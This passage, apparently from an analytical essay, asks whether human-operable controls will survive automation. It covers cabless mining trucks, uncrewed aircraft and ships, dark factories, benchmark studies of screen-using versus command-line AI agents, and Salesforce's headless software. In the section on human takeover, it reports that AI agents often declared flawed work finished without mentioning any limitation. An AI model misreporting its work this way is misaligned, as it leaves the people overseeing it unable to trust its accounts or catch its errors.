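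Other models are newer. SANY launched the SKT145Ei in May 2026. The 50 driverless trucks it sent to Inner Mongolia the following month were the standard SKT145E, according to International Mining's *SANY ships 50 autonomous battery SKT145E trucks to Inner Mongolia* (2026). The technology company EACON and the truck maker Tonly have developed another 90-tonne model, the EQ100E, which Mining Magazine's *Cabless electric mining truck drives 'true' autonomy* also describes. International Mining's editorial director watched it in trials at a coal mine in Xinjiang in July 2026, and has seen other cabless trucks in test programmes whose details are still confidential.

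The AT150 revives Komatsu's 2016 idea. It carries 136 tonnes, has no fixed front or rear, and steers with all its wheels. International Mining's *Bidirectional, cabless & autonomous electric truck goes into operation* (2026) reports that it started work on 30 July at a coal mine owned by the State Power Investment Corporation. In a press release the next month, EACON (2026), which supplies the driving software, quoted its executive Elaine Jin, who described the bigger change as "removing the assumption that mining equipment must be designed around a driver". Her statement comes close to directly denying the second premise, though EACON has an interest in promoting the truck.

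No published figure gives the share of driverless haul trucks that have no cab, but a reasonable guess is between 2 and 5 per cent. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks in surface mines in July 2026, including some equipped for autonomy but not yet using it. Of these, 3,843 were in China. The 100 cabless trucks at Yimin are 1.8 per cent of the world total and 2.6 per cent of the Chinese total. Liu expected to have 300 by 2026, which would raise the shares to about 5 and 8 per cent. The few trucks on trial elsewhere hardly change these shares.

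The true share could be lower, because GlobalData may be missing trucks. An official of the China National Coal Association told Chen and colleagues that more than 4,000 autonomous vehicles worked in China's open-pit coal mines in 2025, but GlobalData counted 2,090 in the whole country in July of that year. The two figures may cover different things, or trucks at different stages of delivery. Confidential fleets would raise the share.

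Whatever the exact number, it describes trucks that mines have already bought, and the market is growing quickly. In 2025 Mining Technology reported that the worldwide count of autonomous trucks had risen by 84 per cent in a year and would approach 5,000 by the end of 2030. GlobalData's count passed 5,000 in 2026, more than four years early. In July 2026 Tonly signed a deal for 800 autonomous trucks with a single customer in Xinjiang, where Guanghui Energy already runs over 1,000 (International Mining, 2026). If one customer ordered 800 cabless trucks, the worldwide share would rise from about 2 to about 14 per cent.

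China is therefore the country to watch. Komatsu has to design for a market in which most mines still employ drivers. A Chinese manufacturer that can sell hundreds of driverless trucks to one buyer can spread the cost of a separate cabless design over all of them. This is the same break-even rule that applies to workplaces. Most driverless trucks still have cabs because people drive the other trucks, and that reason weakens as the number of drivers falls.

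### Taking over a truck that has no cab

Removing the cab takes away the on-board controls and the driver's direct view, but people can still control the truck from elsewhere. SANY (2026) says the SKT145Ei supports both on-site and remote takeover. "On-site" presumably means that someone near the truck uses a portable controller. That would be useful for getting a stalled truck off the road or into a workshop, but not for hauling coal for a whole shift. Mechanics can still reach the truck, and SANY says the new layout makes their work easier.

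The remote connection can be good enough for driving. Huawei gives a delay of 20 milliseconds for the network at Yimin, and a truck at its top speed of 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres in that time. Visibility is a bigger problem. In heavy snow, in sandstorms and at night, the truck's sensors can reliably detect things up to 40 metres away, which the truck covers in less than three seconds at top speed. A remote driver would have to go slower, as would a driver in a cab. So a cabless truck can meet the conditions on access, working controls and readable displays, as long as the network is working.

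The shortage of people and consoles is harder to fix. Rollins, a writer for the mining publication Skillings, reports that some sites using software from the Chinese company CiDi have about one remote supervisor for every 100 trucks, though this isn't an industry standard. If the automation failed, each truck would need its own remote driver, as with Rio Tinto's drills. Running 100 trucks this way would take 100 consoles and about 400 trained people, assuming four teams worked in shifts as Yimin's drivers did before the change.

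An owner who buys 100 ordinary trucks automatically gets 100 sets of human controls, one in each cab. An owner of 100 cabless trucks must decide how many remote stations to buy, and has no everyday reason to buy more than a few. Losing the guarantee of one set of controls per truck seems to me more serious than losing the steering wheels themselves.

Cabs also limit the damage from a fault that affects every truck at once. If the network or the dispatch centre fails, people may be able to move cabless trucks only with a portable controller, but drivers could still take out trucks with cabs one at a time. Bagdad's main difficulty would be finding enough drivers. A mine that also lacked cabs would have to solve that problem too before it could move much rock.

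### Roads laid out for driverless trucks

Mines also have to adapt their roads to automation. CCE Online News' *Automation in Open-Pit Mining* (2026) lists redesigned and regraded pit roads, roadside radar and communications equipment, safety berms (banks of earth along the edge) and a control room. Rollins, writing about Bagdad, adds intersections, maintenance access and blasting procedures. None of these changes has to stop people from driving, and smoother roads with better berms are easier for everyone to use.

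Trucks that drive both ways could push layouts in the opposite direction. They don't need a turning area at the shovel or the dump, and SANY already promotes its shorter truck for narrow roads. Even Komatsu's cabless truck, which could steer with all four wheels, had a turning radius of 15.9 metres, so it would have needed a clear circle about 32 metres across to turn round. A mine that stopped digging such circles would save a good deal of earth-moving. But ordinary trucks could then get in only by reversing, perhaps for a long way, and the mine could no longer borrow or hire replacements with drivers when its own fleet failed. No mine is known to have done this, but EACON's advertising points to the saving.

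Human drivers also slow down driverless trucks, which may have to brake or stop for safety when they meet vehicles driven by people. In 2023, Toyota and Komatsu announced a joint project to automate the light vehicles that carry people and supplies around a mine, so that one system could control all the traffic. People would still ride in those vehicles, but they would have less and less reason to know the roads.

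Some companies are instead moving toward sites where driverless vehicles work alongside vehicles with drivers. According to CCE Online News, 56 driverless trucks worked among more than 800 vehicles with drivers at a coal project in northwest China in 2024. Rollins describes a new Volvo system that automates the company's ordinary FH truck and lets it share a site with conventional traffic, so a quarry doesn't have to replace its whole fleet at once. Mixed sites like these remain easy for people to run because people still do most of the work there.

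New mines can be designed around automated machines more freely than old ones. The owners of Viscaria, a planned underground copper mine in Sweden, have ordered four drills and four loaders that will all work through one automation system, with deliveries from 2027 and production from 2028. Rollins points out that they can design the mine's production areas, networks and procedures around the machines from the start. That freedom could matter more underground than in an open pit, because people underground need breathable air, a refuge and a way out. If a tunnel lacks these and the controls are inside it, it fails the first condition for human operation, which is that a person can reach the controls and survive there.

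### Robot pilots and helicopters without cockpits

Nobody seems to have put a robot in the driver's seat of a haul truck, but engineers have tried it in aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company DZYNE Technologies built ROBOpilot, a frame that replaces the pilot's seat in a small plane. Its cameras read the gauges, and its actuators move the yoke, press the pedals and flip the switches. In August 2019 it flew a 1968 Cessna for two hours in Utah. Its selling point was that a mechanic could later remove the frame, put the seat back and return the plane to a human pilot. ROBOpilot is a clear example of the preservation argument because it uses every human control and leaves them all unchanged.

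PIBOT, from the South Korean university KAIST, does the same with a humanoid. Its developers said in 2023 that it could sit in an unmodified cockpit, work the controls with its hands and use a language model to read flight manuals. They demonstrated it in a flight simulator. Both projects make sense for the reason Gill Pratt gave for rescue robots. The aircraft already exist, in many different models, and nobody wants to rewire each one.

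The American manufacturer Sikorsky has automated the Black Hawk helicopter both with and without a cockpit. In 2022 a Black Hawk with Sikorsky's automation flew with nobody on board and its cockpit intact, so pilots could still have flown it afterwards. In October 2025 the company unveiled the U-Hawk, an older Black Hawk with the cockpit removed. Doors in the nose now open onto a loading ramp, and Sikorsky says the change gives 25 per cent more cargo space. This is a much larger gain than any shown in the specifications of cabless haul trucks, perhaps because a cockpit takes up the front of a helicopter's cabin, while a haul truck's cab sits beside an open tray that is already as big as the axles can bear.

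The U-Hawk is also an exception to the rule that retrofits leave human controls in place. Sikorsky took a flyable helicopter and removed the seats, instruments and sticks. A soldier can send it on a mission from a tablet, but the automation still does the flying, so the tablet gives people who distrust the automation no other way to fly the helicopter. Remote takeover of a truck is different if the remote driver steers and brakes directly.

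At sea, DARPA went further with NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship), a programme to develop a vessel that would never carry a crew. It produced Defiant, a 55-metre ship of about 240 tonnes, which Serco designed and built and DARPA christened in August 2025. Defiant needs no bunks, galley, toilets or bridge. Leaving them out saves space and money, and the designers didn't have to keep the deck safe or the motion bearable for people in rough seas. But the machinery has to keep working for months with nobody aboard to repair it.

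| Vehicle | What people lose | How people can still take over |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna with ROBOpilot | The pilot's seat, temporarily | Remove the frame and refit the seat |
| Black Hawk with automation and a cockpit | Nothing | Board it and fly |
| U-Hawk | Seats, instruments and flight controls | Send it new orders while the automation and the radio link work |
| Defiant | Living space and a bridge | Send orders by radio, or tow it to port for repair |

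Defiant is the hardest of these for people to operate, because a crew that reached it in mid-ocean would find no wheel and nowhere to stand watch. Navies and airlines still have many vessels and aircraft with seats, though. These four examples are demonstrators or small programmes, so we can't tell from them which design will be more common. They do suggest that robots in human seats suit existing fleets, while an organisation that is designing a new vehicle, or is willing to cut up an old airframe, can gain more by removing the seat.

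### Factories that run in the dark

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can keep running with no workers present, so the owner can turn off the lights. Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run one near Mount Fuji, where robots build other robots and can work unattended for up to 30 days. In 2024, the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can also run in the dark. Xiaomi says the factory can make ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds.

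Missing walkways are a bigger obstacle to people in these places than darkness. An electrician could restore the lights in a day, and maintenance workers need lamps anyway when they come in to fix a machine. But where machines fill the floor, as in the dense storage grids that some warehouses use, a technician can reach a broken part only after stopping everything around it. People can repair such a system, but they can't work inside it while it runs.

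The hardest thing to restore is the workstation. A line designed for machines may have no bench, no tray of parts within reach and no point at which a half-finished phone stops long enough for someone to pick it up. If assembling a phone by hand took 20 minutes (another invented figure), matching Xiaomi's capacity would take about 3.3 million hours of work a year, or some 1,700 full-time workers, who would all need workstations. Portable controllers and manual modes wouldn't help much, because they let a technician move only one robot arm at a time, to free a jam or teach it a new position.

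Very large numbers of people still assemble phones in other factories. If Xiaomi's line failed tomorrow, the company could probably send much of the work there, so phone-making as a whole remains human-operable even if that building isn't. Mine haulage also remains human-operable while most mines still have drivers. A site that people can't run becomes a much more serious problem once the sites that could take over its work have been rebuilt the same way.

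## Experiments comparing screens with direct commands for AI agents

A factory owner has to choose between a production line with workbenches and one without, but a program can keep its buttons and also take commands from other programs. For software, the premise that machines will work through human interfaces therefore depends on which route works better for AI agents when both are available. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents the same tasks through a screen and through direct commands.

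### One task done both ways

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, illustrates screen use with a small spreadsheet in its report *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The spreadsheet lists paper, ink and tape for May and June, but the June total is missing. The agent has to fill it in and save the file.

A GUI agent starts with a screenshot of the spreadsheet in a web browser. It reads 130, 52 and 18 in the June column, works out the total and clicks at the coordinates (210, 237), where cell C5 is. Then it types 200 and presses Enter. The next screenshot shows 200 in the cell and the word "Saved" at the top of the window, so the agent ends the task. In a smaller window, or with a pop-up over the cell, the same click would have hit something else.

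An agent that can run code can write a few lines that open the file, add up the three June cells, put the result in C5, save, and read C5 back as a check. It doesn't need a picture of the screen or the cell's position on it. A list of 3,000 items would take hardly any more code.

Screens and direct commands can both work for a short task, but longer tasks can heavily favour one of them. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use a graphical user interface (GUI) with agents that type commands into a command-line interface (CLI). One task was to draw a four-page diagram in the drawing program draw.io, with named pages, labelled boxes and a few connecting lines. The command-line agents could add a page, box or line with one command, and they all finished the diagram. The GUI agents all failed, typically because they used up their allowed steps with most of the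 diagram still to draw.

The result was the opposite when agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, a sound editor. Every GUI agent added them through the program's menus, but every command-line agent failed because its commands could not reliably create labels.

### Accuracy and speed

In 2024 direct commands had a clear lead. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the AI model GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites that researchers host themselves, including a shop, a map and a forum. An agent that could only browse completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks. One that could only call APIs completed 29.2 per cent, and one that could do either completed 38.9 per cent. The browsing agent read a text outline of each page rather than a picture, so it wasn't quite a GUI agent in today's sense.

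One task was to count the changes that the user SaptakS had made to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled down until it ran out of steps, then answered zero. Three lines of code fetched the list through the API and counted SaptakS's entries.

The API agent's lead over browsing depended on how much of each site the API covered. On GitLab, a site for software projects with 988 API calls, the API agent completed 43.9 per cent of tasks, against 12.8 per cent for browsing. Browsing did slightly better on the pages for managing the shop. The forum had only 18 calls, with none for voting on a post. When Song and colleagues wrote 13 more, the API agent's score on the forum rose from 9.4 to 18.9 per cent.

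In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison of GUI and command-line agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions and starting files, and the same automatic checker inspected the final state of the program and its files. The GUI agents could only do what a person can do with a screen, mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents had to use ready-made commands and could not write their own code to change files. Those commands came from a system that *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) presents as a way to give existing programs a second set of controls for AI agents.

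The best GUI agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2 per cent. The difference was larger when both methods used the same model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3 per cent with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9 per cent with a screen and 24.3 per cent with commands.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, and its score rose to 69.3 per cent. This score isn't fairly comparable with the GUI agent's 59.1 per cent, because the repair used information from the checker. For each item that the checker would inspect, GPT-5.5 worked out whether the existing commands could reliably produce it, and they could for only 37.6 per cent of items. It then fixed or added commands for the rest and tested them against the same checker, so the improvement may not carry over to other tests.

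Zhou and colleagues therefore call the 69.3 per cent a diagnostic upper bound, an estimate of how well GPT-5.5 could do on these tasks if it had all the commands it needed. A stronger model might do better with the same commands. The repairs also didn't help everywhere. The GUI agent stayed well ahead in web tasks, with 88.2 per cent against 35.3, and in spreadsheets, where the command-line agent's score fell from 47.2 to 41.7 per cent after the repair.

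*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, reports a smaller comparison using 343 tasks in 14 programs that suit both methods. Its command-line agent had CLI-Anything commands too, but it could also write and run its own code.

| Study | Method and AI model | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Screen, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 seconds |
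| Zhou and colleagues | Commands, GPT-5.5 | 48.2% | 188 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 | 69.3% | 163 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Screen, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Wei and colleagues | Commands and code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both methods, so its results are the most useful to compare. In Zhou's study, it completed 49.1 per cent of tasks with a screen and 25.2 per cent with commands, a gap of 24 points. In Wei's, the gap was only 6 points. Both scores were higher in Wei's study, so its tasks must have been easier, but that alone wouldn't narrow the gap. The most likely explanation is that an agent that can write code doesn't get stuck when a ready-made command is missing.

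Dividing Sonnet's average time by its success rate accounts for failed attempts. In Wei's study, this gives about 14 minutes per correct result with the screen and 3.5 minutes with commands and code. An office that can easily spot failures and retry would choose commands there, even though they are less accurate. In Zhou's study, the same calculation gives about 8 minutes with the screen and 14 with commands, which are fast but fail on most attempts.

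### Why the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed attempts by each of their two best agents. For the command-line agent, 93.8 per cent of the failures came from commands that were missing or didn't work as described. The GUI agent had every feature available, but in 61.3 per cent of its failures it carried out the steps incorrectly, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 38.7 per cent it couldn't find the right menu or control.

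Telling the GUI agent exactly what to do made little difference to its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks to name the menus, buttons and order of steps. GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent. It probably struggled mainly with reading the screen and keeping track of a long series of actions, and newer models should be better at both without any change to the software. A better model still can't call a command that doesn't exist, so someone has to write the command or let the agent write code.

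Some of the screen's advantage comes from details that task instructions leave out. One task asked for a sphere labelled "Planet" in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. A sphere made through FreeCAD's menus gets the internal name "Sphere", and the user can then change its visible label. The command-line agent used "Planet" for both, so the checker, which looked for an object named "Sphere", failed the attempt. A person who only wanted to see a sphere labelled "Planet" might have been satisfied, so checkers based on the screen's default settings may make commands look somewhat worse than they are.

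### Writing the missing commands

Many desktop programs have a layer beneath the buttons that other software can control. CLI-Anything sets out a procedure for finding that layer, matching its functions to what the buttons do, writing commands around them, and testing that the real program produces the right files. For Blender, a 3D graphics program, this produced 53 public commands for tasks such as adding a cube or a light. Yang and colleagues call this an agent-native interface, meaning one that gives agents structured commands and a directly readable description of the software's state.

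The card game *Slay the Spire II* had no ready-made layer of this kind. Yang and colleagues added a small program to the running game that reported the player's cards and available choices and accepted actions such as playing a card. They argue that agents should use commands wherever possible, and that the screen should remain as a fallback and a display for people. If developers take this advice, the second premise will be false for a lot of software, even if the screens remain.

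Developers can also improve a program's commands without having AI in mind. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested agents on 255 tasks in six desktop programs, using four releases of each program from different years. The agents worked through each program's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it offers to programmers, and never saw a screen. The study used two AI models, and in all 12 pairings of model and program, agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest.

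The largest gains were in QGIS, a program for making maps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33 to 65 per cent. In one task, an agent had to colour countries by their economic output, using intervals of equal width. With the old release, the agent had to build 11 intervals by hand from poorly documented functions, and it failed after 33 rounds. The new release has a single function that creates all the intervals, and the same agent finished in 11 rounds.

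Here, people and machines benefited from the same maintenance, as the preservation argument would predict. But the agents benefited from better functions and clearer descriptions of them, not from better screens. A software maker could keep improving the functions and descriptions long after people had stopped using the screens.

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that creates an agent-native interface automatically. ANIS first collects the running program's functions, the objects a script can create and the menu items. An AI model writes a command for each suitable function. ANIS runs the command in the program, saves the file, opens it again, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there. It also looks for a way to read back each property that a command can change. Because there can be thousands of commands, ANIS then groups them by what they act on, such as map layers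 or page layouts. The process took 17 to 36 hours per program.

Agents running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 72.3 per cent of 368 tasks in eight programs with these commands, 68.5 per cent with the programs' own SDKs and 17.4 per cent with commands from CLI-Anything. The model processed 22,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per task with ANIS, compared with 84,400 with the SDKs. Adding a few commands that combine several common steps raised the success rate to 74.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues didn't test GUI agents, so we can't tell whether agents do better with ANIS than with a screen.

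All these success rates are pass@3 scores. The agent attempts each task three times from the same starting point, and the task counts as completed if any attempt succeeds. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 87.5 per cent, because it would fail all three only one time in eight. A user who gets only one attempt would see a lower success rate. For the same reason, ANIS's 72.3 per cent is not comparable with the GUI agent's 59.1 per cent in Zhou's study.

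ANIS's gain in accuracy over the SDKs is modest, at 14 more tasks out of 368, and ANIS did worse than the SDKs in Blender and FreeCAD. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.4 per cent with the SDKs alone. The lower token use is more impressive, and so are the results for a spreadsheet program and an image editor that Wu and colleagues had kept out of ANIS's development. The commands ANIS built for these two programs beat the SDKs in both, though no one had inspected them before the test.

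A screenshot shows an agent what its last action did. Agents need this feedback, but it doesn't have to come from an interface designed for people, because commands can also report the current state. When Wu and colleagues told agents not to use ANIS's commands for reading things back, the success rate fell from 72.3 to 60.3 per cent. In one task, an agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without these commands, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had worked, and left the chair facing sideways. With them, it first checked which way the chair was facing and then turned it correctly.

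### Two very different scores for CLI-Anything

CLI-Anything scored 17.4 per cent in Wu's study and 48.2 per cent in Zhou's, partly because the studies used different commands. Zhou and colleagues picked programs for which CLI-Anything commands already existed, and adjusted the mix of tasks so that it didn't favour either method. Wu and colleagues generated new commands with CLI-Anything's plug-in, and they attribute 98.7 per cent of its failures to missing commands. ANIS produced more than 20 times as many commands for the same programs. The scoring can't explain the gap, since allowing three attempts per task should have raised Wu's figure.

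The AI model seems to matter just as much. Of Zhou's four command-line agents, only GPT-5.5 completed more than about a quarter of the tasks. On spreadsheets, it completed 47.2 per cent, while the two Claude agents in that study completed 5.6 per cent each and Wu's two models scored 5.3 and 6.6 per cent. Perhaps GPT-5.5 was better at finding workarounds with the commands it had. The 48.2 per cent is therefore unusual, and it shows what an exceptionally capable model could do with an incomplete set of commands in mid-2026.

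### Where agents will still need the screen

Agents do better with screens where direct commands are missing, but AI can now write many of the missing commands. In 2024, Song and colleagues added 13 commands to the forum by hand. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 made the repairs in Zhou and colleagues' study, with a person approving each stage, and by October ANIS could build whole sets of commands without seeing the tasks. The GUI agent's lead in Zhou's study is therefore weak evidence that agents will keep using screens.

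ANIS and CLI-Anything work on software that users run on their own computers, and ANIS needs a program that already has functions for scripts. An agent can't inspect another company's server in the same way. If an insurer accepts claims only through its web portal, a claims agent has to use the portal, however well it writes code. It might be able to copy the requests that the portal's pages send, but the insurer can change or block those at any time. Agents will probably stop using screens first for work on their owners' files and programs, and keep using them longest for dealing with other organisations.

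### The newest models

The GUI agents in these comparisons used models from the first half of 2026, and newer models are much better at using screens. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98 per cent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They worked only from screenshots, and most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

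Longer and more varied tasks are still difficult. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the desktop test on which people score about 72 per cent, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 per cent using only the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on this measure, compared with 83.4 per cent on OSWorld. Wrong clicks were a common fault among the models tested.

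OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes for its predecessor. These scores include credit for partly finished work, so an agent can score well while failing to complete many tasks. For example, an agent from Simular AI scored 73.0 per cent with partial credit but fully completed only 28.25 per cent of the tasks, according to a results table from Steel.dev.

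Better screen use weakens the case for switching to commands. TechRadar suggested that businesses may not need special APIs for AI if GPT-6 Astra can use their existing software. This is right about accuracy in ordinary office work. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models' scores rose by only two or three points.

The difference in cost is much larger. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost 17 cents in the browser and about 9 cents with code, while one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 and 94 cents respectively. On a set of longer banking tasks, code was about 80 per cent cheaper for Terra. The figures show how expensive it is to work through pictures of the screen, but they don't give the cost of using an API, because the agents using code edited the files directly without opening Office.

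Switching from screens to code saves money only at a high enough volume, as in the break-even rule for workplaces. At Terra's prices, a firm with 100 office tasks a day would save about $3,000 a year by using code, which wouldn't pay for much engineering. A firm with 50,000 a day would save about $1.5 million. If agents use screens well, small firms may therefore keep them on the screen for years, while the largest users have a strong reason to switch. The AI improvements that make agents better at using screens also make commands cheaper to write, so the break-even volume should keep falling.

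### What a person would find on taking over

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, defend screens partly because users can watch a GUI agent work and step in, whereas commands hide what the agent is doing. Their own system for phones uses commands where they exist and the screen otherwise.

Being able to step in helps a person who has to take over, but watching is a less reliable way to catch mistakes. An error can be tiny on the screen, such as two values in one spreadsheet cell instead of in neighbouring cells. Wei and colleagues had 120 attempts assessed by an AI judge, which used screenshots and the agents' logs, and by a program, which checked the actual state of the software. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 95 attempts, and the program's matched on 113. The agents' own reports are not a reliable check either. In Artificial Analysis' tests, 400 finished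 attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

How easily a person can take over an agent's work also depends on the format the agent keeps it in. CLI-Anything's Blender commands keep the agent's working copy as a text file in a format made for agents, and turn it into a Blender scene only when the agent asks for a picture or other output. A person taking over halfway through would presumably have to convert that file before continuing in Blender's own window. Yang and colleagues want their tools to publish previews that people can inspect, but when they wrote, only five of the 65 tools in the catalogue did. By contrast, an agent that uses code to fill in cell C5 leaves an ordinary spreadsheet that anyone with Excel can open and continue.

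## Whether software makers will keep the screens

Anyone can carry on with an agent's half-finished spreadsheet because Microsoft still makes Excel's windows and menus. The third premise of the preservation argument is that software makers will keep doing this once agents do most of the work. A maker that adds commands for agents doesn't have to remove a single button, so the new commands alone tell us little about the future of the screens. There are four stages a product could be in:

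1. **Both maintained.** The maker keeps improving the screens as well as the commands.
2. **Screens neglected.** The screens still work, but new features and repairs go mostly to the commands.
3. **Agent-only functions.** Agents can do some things in the product that people can't do on a screen.
4. **Screens withdrawn.** People can use the product only through an agent or by programming.

Most of the software that agents use today still has well-maintained screens, and no makers of large business products seem to have removed them altogether. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a rare example of software with agent-only functions. People can read the site, but its makers meant only agents to post. *Salesforce is Going All-In on AI, Neglecting User Interfaces* (Ojstersek, 2026) reports that Salesforce's AI researchers studied 800,000 posts there and found little real discussion. Nobody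 depends on Moltbook, so it does no harm that people can't post, but a payroll program that worked the same way could harm the people who depend on it.

### Salesforce without a browser

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and complaints. It is a good test of the third premise because it has publicly moved towards agents after 25 years of selling software that people click through. In April 2026 it launched Headless 360. People and programs can use headless software without opening its screens.

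Salesforce's launch announcement repeated a question from Parker Harris, one of its co-founders: "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" It described how customer service workers used to open a console, click into a case and update its status by hand. An agent can now update the case through an API, a typed command or a tool that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model discover and use what a program offers.

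In August, Salesforce (2026) extended Headless 360 to its marketing, sales, service and commerce products. Agents could previously do little more than look things up in Salesforce's customer data platform. They can now also bring in new streams of data, sort customers into groups and start marketing campaigns, using nearly 200 API functions. A new MCP server, still in beta, lets an agent find out which records, workflows and rules a company has set up, so a developer no longer has to list them.

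A week later, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, a partnership whose first product puts Salesforce inside Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. Selected pilot customers received it with 37 "skills", written instructions for sales tasks such as preparing for a meeting or reviewing a deal. According to *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026), when a seller asks Claude to update a deal, Claude looks for a skill that fits, reads the instructions and makes the change through Salesforce's MCP server. The server applies the seller's permissions, so Claude can't open records the seller can't.

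AIforce followed in September. It lets people make their own screens by describing them in Claude, Salesforce's workplace chat program Slack, or other apps (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*). A sales manager could ask for a list of contracts that expire this quarter, with a button beside each one for contacting the customer, instead of searching a fixed layout for the same information.

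### What people can no longer reach

Salesforce has apparently not removed any functions from its screens so far, since none of these announcements names one. Salesforce calls the browser optional on its product page *Headless Toolkit*, which uses a newer name for Headless 360, but promises there that its browser screens "are not going away". AIforce also works inside Lightning, the existing set of screens, according to Calimag (2026) in *Salesforce’s AIforce turns CRM data into conversational interfaces*. Companies rarely advertise removals, so this isn't proof, but a large one would probably have led to customer complaints.

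The same product page explains the change by claiming that AI agents "cannot navigate user interfaces to get work done". That is out of date, since the best GUI agents now complete nearly all of the ordinary office tasks researchers give them. Lower cost and greater speed are better reasons to offer commands, and a company can do that without removing its screens.

Agent-only functions are more likely to appear because nobody builds a screen for something new than because someone removes an existing screen. In Salesforce's August announcement, Paramjit Chopra, who runs the medical group MIMIT Health, praised the customer data platform because agents could reach patient information anywhere "without waiting for a purpose-built interface for each one". This saves the group time and money. But if nobody builds those interfaces, the staff can't fall back on them, and it may take years for anyone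 to notice.

Some human controls may also cover fewer tasks. Salesforce's launch announcement describes small panels that appear inside Slack, Microsoft Teams or Claude, such as a card with an approval button or a set of steps for rebooking a flight. An approval card is enough for oversight, but a manager who had to rebook a passenger without the agent would also need to search for seats, compare fares and issue a ticket.

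Even when every function is still on the screen, people may not be able to use the software fast enough. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, told Nuñez that a seller who reads through all the relevant records to plan the day needs "like 10,000 clicks", whereas Claude takes about 30 seconds. At one click a second, 10,000 clicks would take almost three hours, so most mornings sellers presumably looked at fewer records and relied on memory. They could work that way again without Claude, unless their employer had meanwhile given each of them five times as many customers.

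### Is Salesforce neglecting its screens?

Ojstersek, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, left a Salesforce conference in April 2026 convinced that the company was moving investment from screens to automation. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the talks and workshops were about AI. But conference talks show what a company wants developers to notice, and may reveal little about what its engineers work on.

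Some Salesforce staff say similar things. Natalie Pope, a solutions engineer, said that the company's user interface "might not be the future of our business" (Willing, 2026, *Salesforce’s Claudeforce Deal With Anthropic Points to What Comes After the CRM*). Stokes told Nuñez that Salesforce's value lies in its customers' data and the business practices they have built into the software over the years, not in the screens.

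The company's releases, however, still include new work on screens. Ascendix's *Salesforce Spring ’26 Release Notes* lists an improvement that rearranges pages so that people with poor eyesight can read them at 400 per cent zoom. Shrivastava (2026), in *The Salesforce Developer’s Guide to the Summer ’26 Release*, describes new tools for building Lightning screens alongside the headless features. In August Salesforce also let all its customers' developers build screens with React, a popular programming library, while using Salesforce's security and data. Because Salesforce is still investing in human interfaces, it remains in the first stage, in which a company maintains both screens and headless features. The share of its engineers who work on screens, and how that share has changed since 2024, would be much better evidence than either the speeches or the feature lists.

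Income from agents may eventually give software makers less financial reason to keep their screens. Salesforce charges for heavy use by agents. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026) cites a survey in which 75 per cent of customers who had worked out or felt the financial effect of headless access, meaning use of the software without its screens, expected to spend more on Salesforce. Most of the organisations interviewed were still piloting the company's agents, so the expectation is largely untested. If customers do spend more, Salesforce will have a growing source of income that doesn't depend on whether people like its screens.

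*Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff told investors agents' use of Salesforce through MCP and typed commands had risen sixfold, which he offered as evidence that agents won't kill apps. The increase is good evidence that customers still need Salesforce's data and rules, but it doesn't show whether people still use its screens, because agents' calls could rise sixfold while half the workforce stopped logging in.

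Anthropic may resemble such a customer. Its staff told Stokes that they used Salesforce "pretty much exclusively through Claude". People who never open a screen won't complain when it gets slower or a button stops working, so the software maker has little reason to fix it. A company like Anthropic could therefore end up with poorly maintained screens while Salesforce's other customers still had good ones.

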